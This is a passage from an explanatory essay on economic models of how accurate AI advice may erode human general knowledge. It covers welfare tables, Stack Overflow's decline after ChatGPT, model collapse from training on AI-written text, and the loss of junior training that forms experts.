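| 0 (no AI) | 6.1 | 99% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 96% | 73% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 89% | 76% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 58% | 79% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0% | 81% | 0% |

A modestly accurate AI improves decisions, and welfare is highest when its accuracy is about 0.25. Beyond that, each improvement in the advice helps less than the last, and each loss of general knowledge does more damage because less of it remains. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare rises and then falls in this way under fairly general conditions.

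The harm takes time to appear. If an AI with an accuracy of 0.7 arrives when the stock is 6.1, the first cohort to use it gets 80 per cent of decisions right, compared with 67 per cent without AI. The sixth cohort gets 67 per cent right and the eleventh gets 60. An evaluation in the first few years would show a large benefit. The model does not specify how long a cohort lasts, so it does not show whether the decline would take years or centuries.

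### When knowledge tips into collapse

In the example, the stock is still 0.65 at an accuracy of 0.6, but just above that accuracy it cannot sustain itself at any level. Acemoglu and colleagues call the state with no general knowledge "knowledge collapse". They show that it becomes a trap if a 1 per cent fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by more than 4 per cent, which is to say if the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), is greater than 4.

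The number comes from comparing people's effort with the effort needed to maintain a small stock. When the stock halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 5, as in the example, people cut their effort to about 18 per cent, which is too little, so the stock shrinks further. With an elasticity of 2, they cut it only to half, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers.

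The trap requires an elasticity above 4, which is high compared with most economists' estimates of how working hours respond to pay. Those are below 1, although people may give up optional study more readily than paid work. The threshold would be lower if contributions to general knowledge fell faster than effort, for instance because people stopped writing up what they had learned before they stopped learning. Even without the trap, at a lower elasticity, better AI advice still reduces general knowledge, and sufficiently accurate advice still leaves people worse off in the long run.

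Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the result depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured and that probably differs between fields. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that long compulsory training makes effort less elastic in medicine. Radiologists are therefore less likely to fall into the trap than amateur investors, who can stop reading about finance whenever they like.

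### A temporary halt and a cap on accuracy

The model's remedy is to make AI advice less accurate on purpose. A regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and the stock of knowledge recovers. It then restores the advice but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that gives the best long-run decisions. The halt is unnecessary if the stock is still high when the regulator acts, and the cap is unnecessary if the AI is less accurate than that level.

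In the invented example, general knowledge has fallen to 1.3 by the eleventh cohort. Suspending the AI for two cohorts would bring it back to 4.6, slightly more than an AI with an accuracy of 0.2 can sustain. But the first cohort without AI would get 51 per cent of its decisions right instead of 60. In medicine, those extra mistakes would injure patients. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, which a temporary loss does not affect, so their proof that the policy is optimal does not account for the patients harmed during the halt.

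The regulator would also have to know roughly where the best accuracy lies, which depends on the unmeasured elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi consider the proposal politically infeasible and would rather improve how people pool knowledge that others have checked. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare, but the gains diminish quickly. In a very large group, each tenfold increase in the number of people who share knowledge raises the tipping point by only a fixed amount.

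### People who learn for other reasons

Everyone in the model is alike and lives for one period. The humanities scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real societies have overlapping generations. She draws on anthropological research on women past childbearing age, who help feed and teach the young. Senior experts play a similar role in a profession by correcting mistakes and passing on what they know. They do this because they care about their successors or their reputations, so good AI advice about individual cases does not remove their reason to do it.

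Even a small contribution of this kind keeps knowledge from reaching zero and removes the trap, but the stock can still settle at a low level. Suppose that senior experts in the example always add 0.1 units per cohort, about 1 per cent of what the whole group added before AI. With an AI accuracy of 0.7, general knowledge then settles at about 1.4 instead of zero, and people get 61 per cent of decisions right. This is much better than collapse but worse than the 67 per cent they managed without AI. Robbins shows that complete collapse is unlikely wherever such experts exist, but she does not show that the loss would be harmless. Her argument also requires each generation to produce new senior experts.

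neosimbionte, in *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, makes a broader objection. People also learn out of curiosity, vanity, boredom and love of a craft, and these motives survive when AI gives good answers. People still play chess although computers have long been better at it, so the objection has force. But what people enjoy learning may not be what a society needs in an emergency. Chess has millions of devoted amateurs, while few people spend their evenings studying old payroll software for pleasure.

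### If AI adds to general knowledge

In the basic model, AI gives advice about particular cases and never discovers anything of general use. This assumption already looks too pessimistic for mathematics, where AI systems have produced new theorems with formal proofs.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider two ways of relaxing the assumption. If AI helps people pool what they have learned, general knowledge still disappears as the advice becomes very accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort. If AI produces new general knowledge itself, complete collapse becomes impossible, as it does with Robbins's senior experts, but more accurate advice still lowers the stock of that knowledge.

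That last result assumes that the AI's advice improves while its own discoveries stay fixed. In practice, the same progress could improve both. If a better model discovered enough new medicine to outweigh what doctors no longer learned, general knowledge would grow, and the sceptics would be right about the fourth condition. This is most plausible in fields where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and parts of programming, and less plausible where testing an idea requires examining patients for years.

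### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Programmers provide the best evidence on whether people stop contributing to shared knowledge when AI answers their questions. On the website Stack Overflow, they ask and answer questions in public, and anyone can search the posts. AI companies have used these posts as training data.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared posting on Stack Overflow with posting on four similar sites before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users could not officially get ChatGPT. The other two dealt with university and research mathematics, at which the free version of ChatGPT was then poor. If something had reduced posting on technical sites in general, it should have affected these as well.

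Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to comparison sites. The true effect may have been larger, because some people on those sites probably used ChatGPT too. Beginners and experts both posted less, and votes per post hardly changed, so ChatGPT had replaced good questions as well as bad ones. The fall was greatest for the most widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training data.

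New questions on the site have since nearly stopped. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reports 17,938 new questions in December 2024, 3,314 in December 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026. The last figure is more than 99 per cent below the 2014 peak. These counts have no comparison group, and AI cannot explain all of the decline, since weekly posts had already dropped from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 before ChatGPT appeared.

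The effect on general knowledge depends on which questions people stopped asking. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) found that, from 2020 to 2025, almost all of the fall in easy questions was in topics where Stack Overflow already had a lot of material. Difficult questions became a larger share of a far smaller total, so their number may still have fallen. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that, in data up to 2023, questions combining topics that nobody had combined before rose by 3.9 per cent. This supports the sceptics' claim that people turn to harder problems when AI handles the easy ones, but the data cover only ChatGPT's first year, before most of the decline.

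Other communities have declined less than Stack Overflow. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a fall on Stack Overflow but none on Reddit, a general discussion site. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent in the communities where people ask for information, although it cites another study that found an 8.3 per cent fall in Reddit's advice communities. The collapse of Stack Overflow may therefore be an extreme case. Programming questions often have a definite answer that a chatbot can supply, whereas people on Reddit may also want company or someone else's experience.

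Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers who stopped posting may have moved their problem-solving to private chats and company websites. AI companies can train their models on their own users' chats, so the models may not run short of material even if the public record does. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this would turn a shared resource into private property and leave competitors without it. A clinic's AI program could then keep improving while people outside the company that makes it lost the means to learn the subject or check the program's answers.

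### Training on AI-written text

If people write less and AI writes more, future models will learn increasingly from the output of earlier ones. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models degenerate when each generation trains on text from the one before. They called this process model collapse and found that the rarest material disappears first.

Suppose a disease appears in 1 of every 1,000 medical records, and a model generates 1,000 new records, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning it. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them does. A second model trained only on those records would have no information about the disease, and neither would any model trained on its output. Clinics most need a reserve of experts for rare cases like this.

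Developers can guard against model collapse fairly simply by keeping the original records. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not collapse when AI-written data was added to the human data instead of replacing it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that AI-written rewordings of real text make training more efficient, while text produced entirely by models can make the resulting model worse. Model collapse is therefore a danger for careless developers, but not an inevitable result of AI text spreading across the internet.

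However, a model cannot learn from old human data what has changed since the data was collected. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that when models inherit knowledge from earlier ones, the mechanism that preserves facts also preserves those that are no longer true. A program could retain everything radiologists knew in 2020 and still miss a disease that appeared in 2030. An archive protects against forgetting, but someone or something still has to discover new facts.

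### One AI for everyone or several specialised ones

AI can also distort shared knowledge while people still contribute to it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each start with one piece of information and repeatedly adjust their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to. An AI system learns from everyone's beliefs and gives back a summary, which people partly adopt, so the AI then learns from beliefs it has already influenced.

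Suppose that two-thirds of people belong to one group and that everyone is five times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to a member of the other. Even without AI, the larger group has about 76 per cent of the influence on what everyone believes, although it holds only 67 per cent of the information. An AI that gives that group more than 80 per cent of the weight in its training makes the distortion worse, no matter how much the groups mix.

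A developer could try to correct this by giving the smaller group more weight, but too large a correction also misleads people. The right weights depend on who listens to whom and who uses the AI, which the developer does not know exactly. If the AI updates slowly, some range of weights improves learning in every situation the model allows. If it updates too fast, no such range exists, because the AI feeds people's distorted beliefs back to them before they can correct one another.

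The model then compares one global AI with several local ones, each learning about one topic from people who know it first-hand. The local systems improve learning on every topic. Replacing them with the global one makes learning worse on at least one topic, because a single set of weights cannot favour both doctors on medicine and engineers on bridges.

This result applies less clearly to current language models. The global system in the theoretical model has to weight its sources the same way for every topic, whereas a large language model can learn to rely on medical journals for medicine and engineering manuals for bridges. The local systems also have an advantage because they start with information about which group is well informed. The argument supports preserving specialist sources more strongly than it supports avoiding large language models, since no choice of weights helps if doctors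 have stopped contributing.

### The junior work that forms experts

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that as AI makes work cheaper to produce, the economy depends increasingly on experts who can tell whether that work is right. Those experts learned to judge work as juniors, by doing routine tasks beside experienced colleagues. AI now does many of these tasks, so companies save money by cutting the training that would have produced future experts. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop".

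Their equation for the growth of expertise, in plainer notation, is:

Change in H = k × E^γ × (W + f × S)^(1−γ) − q × H

H is the stock of expertise, and E, W and S are the time spent on education, real work and simulated practice. The fidelity f, between 0 and 1, is how much an hour of simulation teaches compared with an hour of real work. A low γ means people learn the job mainly by doing it. The rate at which expertise fades or experts retire is q, and k is a constant.

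Take a profession in which γ is 0.3, and suppose that AI takes over 90 per cent of the routine work that juniors used to do:

| What replaces the lost practice | New expertise, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Twice as much time in education | 25% |
| The same hours of simulation, with fidelity 0.8 | 87% |

Lectures are a poor replacement for practice because education and practice are complements, but good simulation could make up most of the loss. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to provide this simulation, with exercises suited to each learner. Radiology seems well suited to this, since trainees can practise on old scans with known diagnoses. The experiment with Turkish pupils is less encouraging, because those whose AI tutor withheld the answers did neither better nor worse than their classmates.

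Simulation also changes who pays for training. Juniors used to learn while doing work that their employer could sell, but exercises produce nothing to sell, so somebody has to pay for the time spent on them. An employer that pays for this training may lose the worker to a rival, just as a hospital can when it helps maintain a shared reserve.

Catalini and colleagues also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts' corrections to an AI's work become training data that helps the AI replace them. An expert may still gain by selling this knowledge now, even if the profession later has fewer people who can check the AI. Sceptics could welcome this as a way to preserve expertise before experts retire, and it would preserve that expertise if the data captured everything they knew.

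The equation is plausible, but Catalini and colleagues have not estimated it for any profession. They cite research showing lower demand for entry-level workers in jobs exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers. This is consistent with a missing generation of juniors, but it does not show that those who are hired learn less, or that there will be too few experts later.

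Such a shortage would appear slowly. If a profession loses a thirtieth of its expertise each year and new expertise falls to 20 per cent of its former level, it still has about 77 per cent of its original stock after ten years and 49 per cent after thirty. In the first decade, an employer could find plenty of experienced people to check the AI and see little reason to train more. By the time the shortage was obvious, many of the people who could have taught the next generation would have retired.
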